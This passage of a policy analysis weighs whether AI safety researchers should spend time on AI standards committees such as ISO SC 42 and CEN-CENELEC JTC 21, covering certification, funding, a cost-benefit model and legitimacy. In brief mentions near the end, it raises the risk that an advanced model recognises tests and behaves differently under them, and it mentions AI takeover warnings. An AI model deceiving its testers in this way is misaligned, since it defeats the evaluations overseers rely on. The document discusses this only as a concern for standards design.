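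OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) and *Trust Portal* mention several ISO standards on security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft's certificate covers how Microsoft manages the service, so it is poor evidence about how OpenAI trains the models.

ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). An organisation must assess its risks, and also the impact of any system that could seriously affect people or society. But the standard governs the organisation's processes, not whether it may release a particular system, and it leaves laws, contracts or circumstances to determine which risks are unacceptable. Google Cloud tells customers in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A developer could therefore keep its certificate and still release a dangerous model, as long as it had followed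 its own procedures.

A certificate may also cover only part of a company's work. Google's covers the products Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and the company's description does not mention the laboratory that trains the Gemini models. Auditors examine only a sample of a company's work. When EY CertifyPoint certified Google's cloud business against a general quality management standard, it wrote on the certificate that it gave no assurance about the organisation's performance.

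A certificate does show that an accredited outsider has checked that a management system exists, which readers can't learn from a company's own description. Preparing for an audit may also make a company assign responsibilities it had left vague, or write down a procedure that only a few employees knew, but neither Anthropic nor Google describes such a change in its announcement. Anthropic says its certification builds on earlier work, including its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so that policy came before the certificate. An auditor's report listing faults that Anthropic then corrected would be much stronger evidence of influence.

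The certificates are also more a success for ISO than for safety researchers. Gealy's SC 42 projects are still in development, and no public source connects a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 to a safety nonprofit. The certificates show that some frontier developers will adopt a formal AI standard when it suits their business, but not that the same developers would adopt one that might stop a release.

Adoption also appears to be uncommon. Roberts and Ziosi heard that few companies use international AI standards, partly because they face so many overlapping documents from ISO, industry groups and governments. There is no public record of who uses which standard, and companies have more reason to announce a certificate than to disclose that they read a standard and ignored it.

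### Standards in safety frameworks

Frontier developers mention AI standards in their frameworks, usually briefly. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and frontier safety laws. xAI also refers to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and promises to evaluate them during annual reviews and integrate them into its "benchmarks and safeguards". ISO/IEC 42001 sets no tests for a model to pass, so it is unclear what integrating it into a benchmark would mean. Neither passage links a particular clause of a standard to something the company does.

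The companies are more specific about security standards than about AI standards. OpenAI says it has aligned its security and privacy programme with four numbered ISO standards, and xAI names the revision of the NIST publication it follows. Both companies also have outside auditors examine their security controls. This supports the arguments of Cihon and of Roberts and Ziosi. Information security is an older field with settled methods, and business customers ask for proof of it. Developers follow its standards in detail, but mostly mention AI standards in introductions.

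The influence of the EU's Code of Practice is easier to see. A footnote in xAI's framework says that the company followed the Code's safety chapter in identifying its main risks. OpenAI (2026) presented its framework as explaining how its practices meet California's law and the Code. Both companies now promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which the Oxford team had found missing or unclear in the 2025 frameworks. OpenAI also counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its section on accepting risk sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

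Ideas from formal standards may have reached the companies through the Code. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Code builds indirectly on risk management standards as well as on the companies' own frameworks. The Code's influence on the companies is documented, at least for xAI, but the influence of any standard on the Code is much less clear. The companies could also have adopted the same terms from nuclear or aviation safety, or from one another.

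OpenAI also acknowledges a safety nonprofit unusually clearly, saying that its framework draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, an early form of safety framework. METR's idea therefore influenced a frontier developer's policy without first becoming a formal standard.

### California's reference to standards

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standard or require a developer to follow one.

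The law could still make a voluntary standard binding on a developer that chooses to include it in its framework. Suppose SC 42 publishes 42119-8 with a clause requiring testers to look for dangerous capabilities, and a developer promises in its framework to follow that clause. The developer must then keep that promise, and may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has done so.

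Most developers will probably prefer phrases such as "informed by", which are almost impossible to breach. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. It would have to justify the change within 30 days, but the law does not require the justification to be good. ARI wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

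California's legislators knew they had chosen a mild law. In its analysis, an Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill the governor had vetoed in 2024. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. There was a reason not to name a standard, since requiring ISO/IEC 42001 would have tied developers to a document from 2023. Anthropic has argued for transparency rules that can change as experts agree on better practices.

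xAI's framework suggests that the law has affected what companies write. The version from xAI (2025) is dated 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, and already named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. It also mentioned the Frontier Model Forum's best practices, which no longer appear in the corresponding passage of the June 2026 version. The timing makes it likely that xAI included the passage to satisfy the law, but xAI does not say so.

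The law may also have given developers a reason to join the committees, since a company that expects laws to mention standards has more reason to help write them. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, which it did not need for its products to function. By June 2026 OpenAI said it was taking part in SC 42, though it does not attribute this to the law. Its participation could make a demanding standard harder to agree on, but could also make any agreed standard more likely to affect OpenAI.

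### From a sentence to a decision

A safety researcher on a committee hopes that a sentence in a standard will eventually make a developer test more thoroughly or delay a release. The table shows which steps between the standard and those changes have public evidence.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A formal AI standard leads a developer to seek certification | Anthropic's and Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Documented |
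| Certification changes how the developer manages catastrophic risk | No published before-and-after comparison | Assumed |
| Developers refer to AI standards in their frameworks | Short passages by OpenAI and xAI | Documented |
| Those standards changed the practices in the frameworks | No clause-by-clause connection | Assumed |
| California's law caused the references | The date of xAI's earlier version | Likely |
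| A safety researcher's wording in a formal standard changed a release decision | None known | Assumed |

The missing evidence does not prove that standards have no effect, because companies make release decisions in private and the standards that safety researchers have helped to edit are still unfinished. But anyone who joins a committee to change a frontier developer's conduct is relying on causal links that nobody has yet observed.

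SB 53 may make some changes in developers' behavior easier to observe. It requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish a justification for each material change. If 42119-8 appears at the end of 2027, researchers can compare the frameworks from before and after, and look for a developer that added a test and cited the standard as the reason.

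## What standards work costs, and what else the same people could do

Nobody has yet seen a clause written by a safety researcher change a frontier developer's decision, but even a small chance of that may justify the work if it takes few resources. Standards work has cost very little money. Researchers' time is harder to spare, because AI safety now has more promising projects than people to carry them out.

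### What the grants add up to

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in AI safety and has recommended at least seven grants for work on AI standards. Most went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research on threats to humanity's survival, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The seventh, to the AI Standards Lab, is listed on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of the money.

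| Recipient | Date | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | July 2021 | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | July 2021 | $25,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | April 2022 | $210,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | April 2022 | $20,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | February 2024 | $713,000 | Open Philanthropy |
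| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | February 2024 | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Standards Lab | Undated | $200,000 | Good Ventures |

The total is $1,668,000, about the size of the funder's average AI safety grant. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, put that average at $1.67 million and the median at about $257,000. Five of the seven standards grants were below the median.

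This total may be too low, because general grants to safety nonprofits can also pay for standards work. But the 2024 grants were for risk management frameworks and the analysis of standards, so much of the money probably paid for documents like the Berkeley profiles rather than for participation in committees.

The February 2024 grants came to $913,000. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's commitments that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million, about 180 times as much. The forum post estimated the funder's 2024 AI safety giving at only $63.6 million, probably because it relied on published grants. Even by that estimate, standards received about 1.4% of the total.

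The funder's commitments have since grown, reaching $351 million in 2025, and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, which is equivalent to the total of all seven standards grants about every three and a half hours. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes a single grant of $2,937,000 to Stanford for a test of AI agents' hacking abilities.

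Such a small share isn't necessarily a mistake, because a committee member needs a salary, a laptop and train tickets, while a benchmark may need several programmers and a lot of computing power.

But the low cost can make a committee member hard to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects look elsewhere first. One expert on one committee can easily cost less than $200,000 a year. The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000, which is about the right size, but *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, warned that the fund was in transition and might pay late.

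### Hours and people

There is no good public figure for the hours committee work takes. JTC 21 surveyed its members about this in 2025 but circulated the results internally, and ETUC's later account of the survey gives no hours. Job advertisements are the next best evidence.

The AI Standards Lab asked volunteers for two to five hours a week to review others' draft contributions, or five to ten to write or co-write new ones, according to Effective Altruism's *Research Volunteers*. A year of writing at that rate would take a volunteer roughly 250 to 500 hours. The Lab also sought two or three full-time research analysts for 8 to 12 months at $25 to $35 an hour, according to Holtman (2023) in *Open positions*. At 40 hours a week, an analyst on the top rate would earn about $73,000 in a year, so a $200,000 grant could pay two of them and leave some money for travel and overheads.

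Editing a standard takes much more time than contributing to one. A researcher could review someone else's clause in an afternoon, but editing would be hard to fit around another job. ETUC reported in September 2025 that a committee draft of the European risk management standard had received more than 1,300 comments. If the project leaders spent 15 minutes on each, they would need about eight weeks of full-time work (325 hours), not counting meetings or the 400 reconsideration requests that followed.

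Very few safety researchers seem to work on standards full time. SaferAI has a head of standardisation and has advertised for a full-time researcher, according to *Standards Researcher* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Adding Holtman and the Lab's two or three analysts gives five or six people, if every post was filled and they all worked at the same time. There may be others whose employers do not advertise.

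The time required also keeps out people with other concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) reports that most of the experts consulted about civil society's role in the European standards described barriers they considered prohibitive, including the time commitment, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

### A simple model

The opportunity cost of a person's hour on a committee is the value of their best alternative use of that hour. The people who discussed *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* in 2022 recognised this cost, but none of them tried to quantify it.

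A rough model needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the researcher changes the text in a way that matters
- q, the chance that the changed text then binds a frontier developer
- r, the amount by which this reduces the risk of a catastrophe
- h, the hours the researcher spends

The expected benefit per hour is then p × q × r ÷ h. The table shows this for two imaginary researchers. All the numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the columns is meaningful.

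| | Researcher A: a standard for high-risk systems | Researcher B: a standard for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of changing the text | 30% | 10% |
| q, chance that it binds a frontier developer | 2% | 20% |
| r, reduction in risk if it does | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| h, hours | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected reduction in risk | 0.6 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Reduction per hour | 0.2 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

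Researcher A is three times as likely to win the argument in committee but achieves only a fifth as much per hour. The difference comes mostly from q. Raising p to 100% through brilliant negotiation would multiply A's result by only 3.3, while moving to a text that frontier developers have to follow would multiply it by ten.

Safety researchers may therefore focus too much on whether they can get a seat or become an editor. Either would raise p, which is already the highest number in the chain for someone like Gealy. The more doubtful number is q, and a committee member has little control over it because it depends on the Commission, California's law or the developers.

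Nobody knows r to within a factor of ten, and perhaps not to within a hundred, but some comparisons don't require it. If a researcher is choosing whether to propose a requirement for a formal standard or for some other document, r is about the same in both cases, so the choice depends on p, q and h. The researcher does need to estimate r when the alternative is to study how models deceive their testers, because that work might reduce the risk by a very different amount.

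The model is easy to misuse because p should measure only the difference the researcher makes. If a consumer group or a company engineer would have proposed the same sentence a month later, p is close to zero, even if the researcher can point to the sentence in the published standard. The model also leaves out the skills and contacts people gain on a committee, which Cihon valued, and any harm they do by taking part.

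### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most instructive alternative, because it used similar skills for a similar purpose and had a much higher q. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies, civil society and others commented. Safety researchers were prominent among the experts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risk from AI, chaired the working group on technical measures against the most serious risks. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

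Work on the Code began in autumn 2024, and the Commission published the finished version on 10 July 2025. The standards for high-risk systems, which the Commission had requested in May 2023, were then still in committee. The Code's drafters had some advantages over JTC 21, since they did not need approval from thirty-odd national bodies and were writing for a few companies with similar products.

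Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the Code are mandatory. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's governments, accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. As ETUC explained, a company that signs has less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that has to prove compliance by its own methods. Signing offers close to what a harmonised standard does, but without the presumption of conformity.

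Safety researchers gained a good deal. The AI Act's extra duties for the most capable models cover loss of control over a model, a risk that would be hard to fit into the narrowed scope of prEN 18228. The Code also influenced the safety frameworks of xAI and OpenAI, and no formal AI standard has had a comparable effect on a frontier developer.

Gealy and Holtman could not simply have chosen to lead the drafting of the Code, because the Commission selected the chairs, although nonprofits could comment on drafts. Someone who has learned to write precise requirements for JTC 21 can also write them for a code. The opportunity to work on the Code has passed for now, and the next code the Commission began, in November 2025, is about labelling AI-generated content. The Scientific Panel, a new expert group, advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, and serving on it may be a better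 use of a well-known researcher's time than joining a standards committee.

### Other uses of the same skills

Someone who can turn a vague worry into a testable requirement could also do several other kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals listed six areas of AI governance, with technical standards as one example within one area. The other areas included detailed policy proposals for governments, policies that frontier companies could adopt, and law.

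A state law like SB 53 binds every developer above its threshold, but passing one is difficult. A bill needs the approval of both houses of the legislature and the governor, and California's governor vetoed a stronger bill the year before SB 53 passed. Somebody could work on a bill for two years and end with nothing. A standards committee more often produces something, but frontier developers may be able to ignore it.

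Government safety institutes pay their own staff, so when a researcher joins one, the nonprofits lose a colleague but spend no money. The institutes' measurement advice can later reach SC 42 through a national body. But the work depends on who is in office, as commenters on AI 800-1 found out. Officials also can't easily criticise a developer in public.

Advising a developer on its safety framework is probably the fastest way to change practice. A company can adopt a good suggestion within weeks, and METR's proposal reached OpenAI's framework without a ballot. In the model, q is close to 100% for that one company, as long as it remains willing. But a company under commercial pressure may drop the suggestion just as quickly. Later getting the same rule into a standard would give some protection against this.

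Evaluation research, which develops tests of what models can do, has become an important competitor to standards work for people and money. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, uses manipulation as an example in arguing for more independent evaluation. It found that Google was the only major lab whose safety framework formally tracks a model's ability to persuade or manipulate people, although frontier models are already good at this. A researcher could propose a clause in SC 42 requiring developers to test for manipulation, but they would need a decent test first. Otherwise, the clause would require something that nobody knew how to do.

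For this reason, the order of the work may matter more than the choice between the two. Singapore's proposal for 42119-8 relied on joint tests that government institutes had already run. A group that builds a good test for manipulation, publishes the method and then spends a few hundred hours getting it into a standard could have a much higher p than one that brings the committee only a concern.

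### How much depends on timelines

People who expect dangerous AI soon have less use for a standard that arrives late. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, giving a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

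A European standard takes six years on average, so one that began in early 2027 would appear around the start of 2033. This is more than three years after the end of the period Christiano warned about, and seven years before Erdil's median.

The model can account for this with one more factor, the share of the danger that remains when the text takes effect. Suppose someone who agrees with Christiano thinks 20% of it will remain in 2033, and someone closer to Erdil thinks 70% will. These numbers are invented too, though Erdil's median implies that at least half the chance of full automation comes after 2040. If researcher B is starting a new European standard, the benefit per hour falls from 1 in a billion to 0.2 in a billion on the first view and 0.7 in a billion on the second. The disagreement about timelines therefore changes the benefit by a factor of 3.5, which is a lot, but less than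 the tenfold difference in q between the two researchers.

Timelines matter much less for work that is nearly finished. ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the specification for testing language models, might appear at the end of 2027, when almost two of Christiano's three years would remain. Gealy has already learned the procedure and become the editor, and leaving would not recover the hours that took. His choice therefore depends on the benefit of the remaining hours, which include those in which the group settles the wording. Someone with the same beliefs about AI who has never attended a meeting would first need a year or more of preparation. It would be consistent for Gealy to stay and for that person to do something else.

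Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has moved towards shorter timelines. Its request for proposals gave the next 15 years as an example of when AI could cause a catastrophe. By the autumn of 2026, it thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years and had a team planning for that possibility. But it considered most of its work worth doing even if AI developed slowly, and its other AI teams hedged across different timelines. Under that approach, a few people would still work on standards, because standards would be badly needed if transformative AI did not arrive until 2040 and nobody had started developing them.

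### Who should do the work

Alignment researchers are probably the wrong people to do most standards work. An alignment researcher who spends 500 hours drafting and negotiating a clause gives up 500 hours of research that few others can do. A safety engineer from aviation or the space industry could do the drafting and consult the researcher for perhaps 20 hours. The engineer would give up other work too, but there are many more aviation safety engineers than people who study how an AI might deceive its testers.

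The engineer may also be better at it. Much of a risk management standard is about hazards, tests and residual risk, which engineers in those industries deal with every day. They are used to arguing over "shall" and "should", and they have seen what companies do with loosely worded requirements. Gealy, for example, has a background in spacecraft operations and testing. The Commission considers JTC 21 short of technical expertise, so the committee has reason to welcome such people.

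A standards specialist can also follow several drafts and call on a researcher only when a difficult question comes up. Cihon suggested this to the labs in 2022. The AI Standards Lab works similarly, turning published AI safety research into the language of standards. Researchers contribute the original paper and perhaps check that the standards text preserves its meaning.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an engineer trained on aircraft may assume a system behaves the same in a test as in service. An advanced model may behave differently if it can recognise a test, so the engineer could write a well-worded clause that a deceptive model would pass. The confidentiality rules make such an error harder for outsiders to catch. At least one participant should understand this problem well enough to notice it, even if the others do most of the writing.

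Experienced engineers would also cost more than the AI Standards Lab offered in 2023. Karnofsky paid at least $75 an hour, more than twice the Lab's top rate, for case studies that needed no expertise. A full-time year at that rate would cost about $156,000. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay this, but it is not much for a field in which Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new alignment research organisation. The funder says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Hiring engineers who would otherwise have stayed in aviation adds people to the field, which moving an alignment researcher to a committee does not do.

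### Does neglect make the work more valuable?

Advocates can argue that so few people do this work that one more would make a large difference. The first safety researcher on a committee can object to the worst clauses, which leaves a tenth with less to add. Corporate Europe Observatory's study of JTC 21, reported by Euronews (2025), found that 78 of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, and only 9% represented civil society. That 9% is about 13 people, so one newcomer would increase civil society's numbers by about 8%, compared with about 1% for a newcomer from industry.

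The European Commission (2025) replied that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. It agreed that industry was still in the majority, but considered this normal for highly technical documents that need industry's input. The larger total does not weaken the argument much, particularly since most of the civil society members presumably represented consumers, workers or equality rather than concerns about catastrophic risk.

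A better objection is that people may neglect a task because it isn't worth doing. Neglect raises p but not q, and if q is about 2%, a shortage of safety researchers on the committee for high-risk systems could mean that most of them have sensibly chosen other work.

JTC 21 also already has many inexperienced members. A slide presentation published by the Council of the European Union lists among the committee's difficulties the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before joining. A safety researcher with good ideas but no knowledge of the procedure adds to that number, and the small drafting groups of October 2025 leave such a person even less to do. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The risk standard is forecast for publication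 in March 2027, which would miss that date, but it is still too far along for a newcomer to change much.

A newcomer benefits most from a project's neglect early on, when the scope is open and nobody has become attached to a wording. Gealy's preliminary item on the safety of AI models and the American project on frontier AI risk management are both at that stage. An engineer who joined either in early 2027 would have a reasonable chance of shaping the outline. Both also cover systems that frontier developers build, so q should be higher than for a standard that covers hiring software.

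## Whether taking part lends credibility to weak standards

A safety researcher who joins a standards committee could do harm there as well as use up time. Cihon thought in 2019 that experts lend legitimacy to a standard by helping to write it, and he counted this as an advantage. If the standard is weak, the same legitimacy helps a company argue that it has done enough. This objection to taking part depends on five claims:

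1. A standard gets some of its authority from the people who helped write it.
2. Standards bodies, officials or companies use safety researchers' presence in this way.
3. The finished text asks for less than the risk requires.
4. The text would carry less weight if the researchers had stayed away.
5. The harm from that extra weight is greater than the good the researchers did by improving the text.

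An objector needs to establish all five points. Many people who call AI standards weak have argued only that the standards require too little, which is as much a reason to join a committee and try to strengthen them as it is to stay away.

### Where a standard gets its authority

The chair of JTC 21 agrees that authority comes partly from the participants. In his conference talk *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, Hallensleben (2025) said that standardisation has two deliverables, a visible set of consistent technical documents and the invisible consensus of "all relevant stakeholders". On his slide, an arrow leads from these words to "legitimacy". He listed several divisions the consensus has to bridge, including the one between industry and civil society. His list also mentions the "safety and security communities", but he probably meant engineers who write product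 safety and cybersecurity standards, not people worried about catastrophe.

On this view, a committee needs some of its critics to take part. A text that only companies had agreed to would be hard to tell from an industry guideline.

The law is another source of authority, and for a harmonised standard it is probably the more important one. In *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 article on how the EU controls the bodies that write its standards, Hennessy and Mügge draw on theories of two kinds of authority. A government can grant authority to a private body and later withdraw it, or a body can have authority because its audience thinks its rules deserve respect. Once the Commission cites a European standard, the presumption of conformity applies regardless of who wrote the text. ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the planned specification for testing language models, will have no such backing, so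 buyers and auditors will have to be persuaded that it is good. A respected safety researcher can therefore lend more credibility to a document that has no legal backing.

### Who cites the participants

There is good evidence that officials and standards bodies point to civil society's participation when they defend the European process. The European Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have secured "effective participation" by groups including societal stakeholders. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about company influence, the Commission replied that there were clearly more civil society experts than for other safety laws.

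JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness also linked participation to trust, writing in CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* that involving societal stakeholders would help "build trust in these technologies". The group expected this trust to come from standards that reflect society's concerns, so it was not asking for token participation. But people outside the committee can see who was invited much more easily than they can see whether the committee listened to them.

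The most awkward example comes from October 2025, when the standards bodies asked for a small drafting group to finish six late drafts. CEN-CENELEC defended this exceptional step partly by saying they had consulted the "Annex III organizations", the four groups the EU recognises as representing small companies, consumers, the environment and workers. Those groups' participation thus helped justify a decision that left most experts with less to do.

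None of this concerns safety nonprofits in particular. The Commission's list of active civil society groups did not mention SaferAI. Nobody seems to have defended a European standard by pointing out that people worried about catastrophic risk helped to write it.

Critics have not made the charge against safety nonprofits either. Corporate Europe Observatory objects to the dominance of companies. It came closest to the subject in early 2025, when it noted that Yoshua Bengio was among the chairs for the Code of Practice but argued that companies would still do most of the work in workshops closed to other groups. It did not accuse him of lending the companies credibility. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes work by Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw, who also direct their criticism at well-resourced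 companies. They want the Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards by issuing common specifications, which it can write itself.

The charge that taking part lends credibility to weak standards would be easier to make in the United States. NIST publishes the names of its consortium's members, and seven safety nonprofits stayed on the list after NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name.

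### What the membership counts show

Critics often judge a standard weak because many company employees worked on it. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 came from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The Commission later gave the Ombudsman a very different count, citing the inclusiveness group's 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts could both be right. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independents, the companies' share would drop from 55% to 38%. Consultants are hard to classify because they do not have to disclose which client is paying them to attend.

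Each count has other weaknesses. A consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, so Corporate Europe Observatory's method may favour consultants, although the organisation saw no reason to think it favoured any group. The Commission's answer combines four groups in one figure, so it does not show how many experts came from civil society.

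The national committees, which decide how countries vote, look less balanced. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and two of the 89 members of the British one. Companies supplied 30 of the 52 listed members in the Netherlands. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations.

Numbers can also create an appearance of agreement. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, who all turned out to have the same line manager. A chair judging whether there is consensus would see support from seven countries. If a safety researcher in the same meeting says nothing, the chair may reasonably count the silence as agreement too.

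### Whether the texts are weak

Company employees can write a demanding standard, so the membership counts do not prove that the standards are too weak. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is better evidence. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that American interests and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's concept of risk, which covers risks to the organisation. The expert thought this would have let companies balance profit against human rights, and said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the concept until JTC 21 had to apply it under a law.

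The source is anonymous, but the Commission confirmed that ISO's concept of risk does not fit the Act. A large international committee had evidently agreed on several documents without objecting to a definition of risk that was unsuitable for protecting the public.

A safety researcher's main complaint about the European risk management standard would be that the draft lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. How serious this is depends on what people use the standard for. It may be adequate for software that ranks job applicants, but the objection to lending it credibility becomes much stronger if a frontier developer presents compliance as proof that a general-purpose model is safe.

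The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has closed the case that Corporate Europe Observatory brought. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and she noted that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. The headline of the Ombudsman's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only this request, so someone who read only the headline might think the Commission had lost.

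The decision weakens the objection a little, because the Commission should reject a text that falls short of the AI Act. But the Commission compares a standard with the Act and with its own request, so a text could pass and still do little about the dangers that safety researchers join the committee to address. Anjinho judged the Commission's conduct, not whether companies dominate JTC 21, so her decision supports neither side of that argument.

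### Whether anyone would notice their absence

Few people outside a standards committee know who sat on it. Corporate Europe Observatory had to search LinkedIn to identify members, and someone who bought the published standard would have to do the same. This confidentiality makes a researcher's influence hard to prove, but it also makes it hard for others to use the researcher's name to make a weak standard look credible.

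A safety nonprofit therefore lends credibility mostly by advertising its own role. It does so with good reason, since funders want results and a project leader's title is one of the few it is allowed to disclose. If it worries about endorsing a weak text, it could describe its role more modestly or say in the same announcement what the draft still lacks.

Cihon replied in 2019 that committees would write standards with or without safety researchers. This is clearly true of JTC 21, which has a request from the Commission and about 200 experts. It is less clearly true of Gealy's preliminary project in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, which might end if he left. A safety researcher who thought that project was producing a harmless-looking document with no substance could perhaps stop it by leaving. But the person leading a project at such an early stage also has the best chance of improving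 it.

People who favour taking part also argue that staying away leaves companies to write the text. A member of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work in practice and at most five did the writing. In a group that small, one competent person from outside industry can matter a good deal. The civil society members Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believed they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They may have overrated their own work, but they were otherwise very critical of the process and had not concluded that they should leave.

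Participants can also warn others. Corporate Europe Observatory's report relied on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. It led to a complaint, a 14-month inquiry and suggestions from the Ombudsman, which would probably not have happened if every critic had stayed out of standards work. Some participants spoke openly, including Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, who warned that a company could meet every requirement in a standard while its system still caused harm.

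Others would speak only anonymously. The policymakers, standards writers and civil society members whom Hennessy and Mügge interviewed would also talk freely only off the record. The public can learn from such warnings that a committee has a problem, but rarely which clause is weak or who weakened it.

### How much harm would be too much

Even if all the claims above were true, whether taking part did more harm than good would depend on what the standard displaced. The most serious danger is that lawmakers see safety experts on the committee, assume the experts are handling the problem well, and drop a stricter law.

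Some invented numbers illustrate how large this effect would have to be. Suppose a standard would prevent 8 units of harm without the researchers' improvements and 10 with them, while a stricter law in its place would prevent 30. If the law has a 20% chance of passing when the researchers stay away, taking part does net harm only if it reduces that chance below 12%. Two or three little-known researchers are unlikely to affect a legislature that much.

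Now suppose their improvements are worth only 0.2 units. Taking part would do net harm if it cut the chance of the law from 20% to below 19.2%, and a few well-publicised names might do that. The objection is therefore strongest against researchers who change very little, especially if they advertise their involvement. Outsiders cannot identify these researchers while the minutes stay closed, but the researchers themselves should have a fair idea of whether the objection applies to them.

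### Refusing to agree

Holtman thinks participants have more power than this suggests, because they can always decline to agree. If the experts accept no method for showing that a kind of AI is safe enough, that kind of AI has no way to comply with the standard. Holtman expects the extreme cases to be the easiest, because experts will quickly agree that they cannot verify a system known to be wildly unpredictable.

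This would reverse the usual advantage of whoever wants a weaker text, because a company that needed the standard would have to convince the sceptics, who could wait. Holtman acknowledges that the AI Act gives companies other legal options, though he does not think these let them avoid all expert scrutiny. For most high-risk systems, however, the provider checks its own compliance, so outside experts may not look at its reasoning unless an authority investigates. If the sceptics refuse to agree, the company does not get the presumption of conformity, but it may still be able to put the system on the market.

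A committee can also delete the disputed requirement, as Pouget and colleagues point out in the guide Holtman helped update, or replace the requirement with an easier one.

A draft standard for software that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first might include a clause requiring the provider to show that the software makes no more errors in service than it did in testing. If nobody knows how to show this for software built on a language model, and the clause stays, such software cannot comply. But somebody may propose that the provider instead document how it estimated the error rate, which any provider can do. The change takes one line and looks like a sensible compromise, but it would leave the experts who refused to approve a bad method with no real requirement.

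The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that refusing to accept a standard can work. The dispute delayed the European quality management standard for more than a year, and JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own text and go through the international one line by line. The law supported the objectors' position. Companies that wanted a usable standard could not get one by waiting for the objectors to give in, because the Commission considered the international text unsuitable and would not have cited it.

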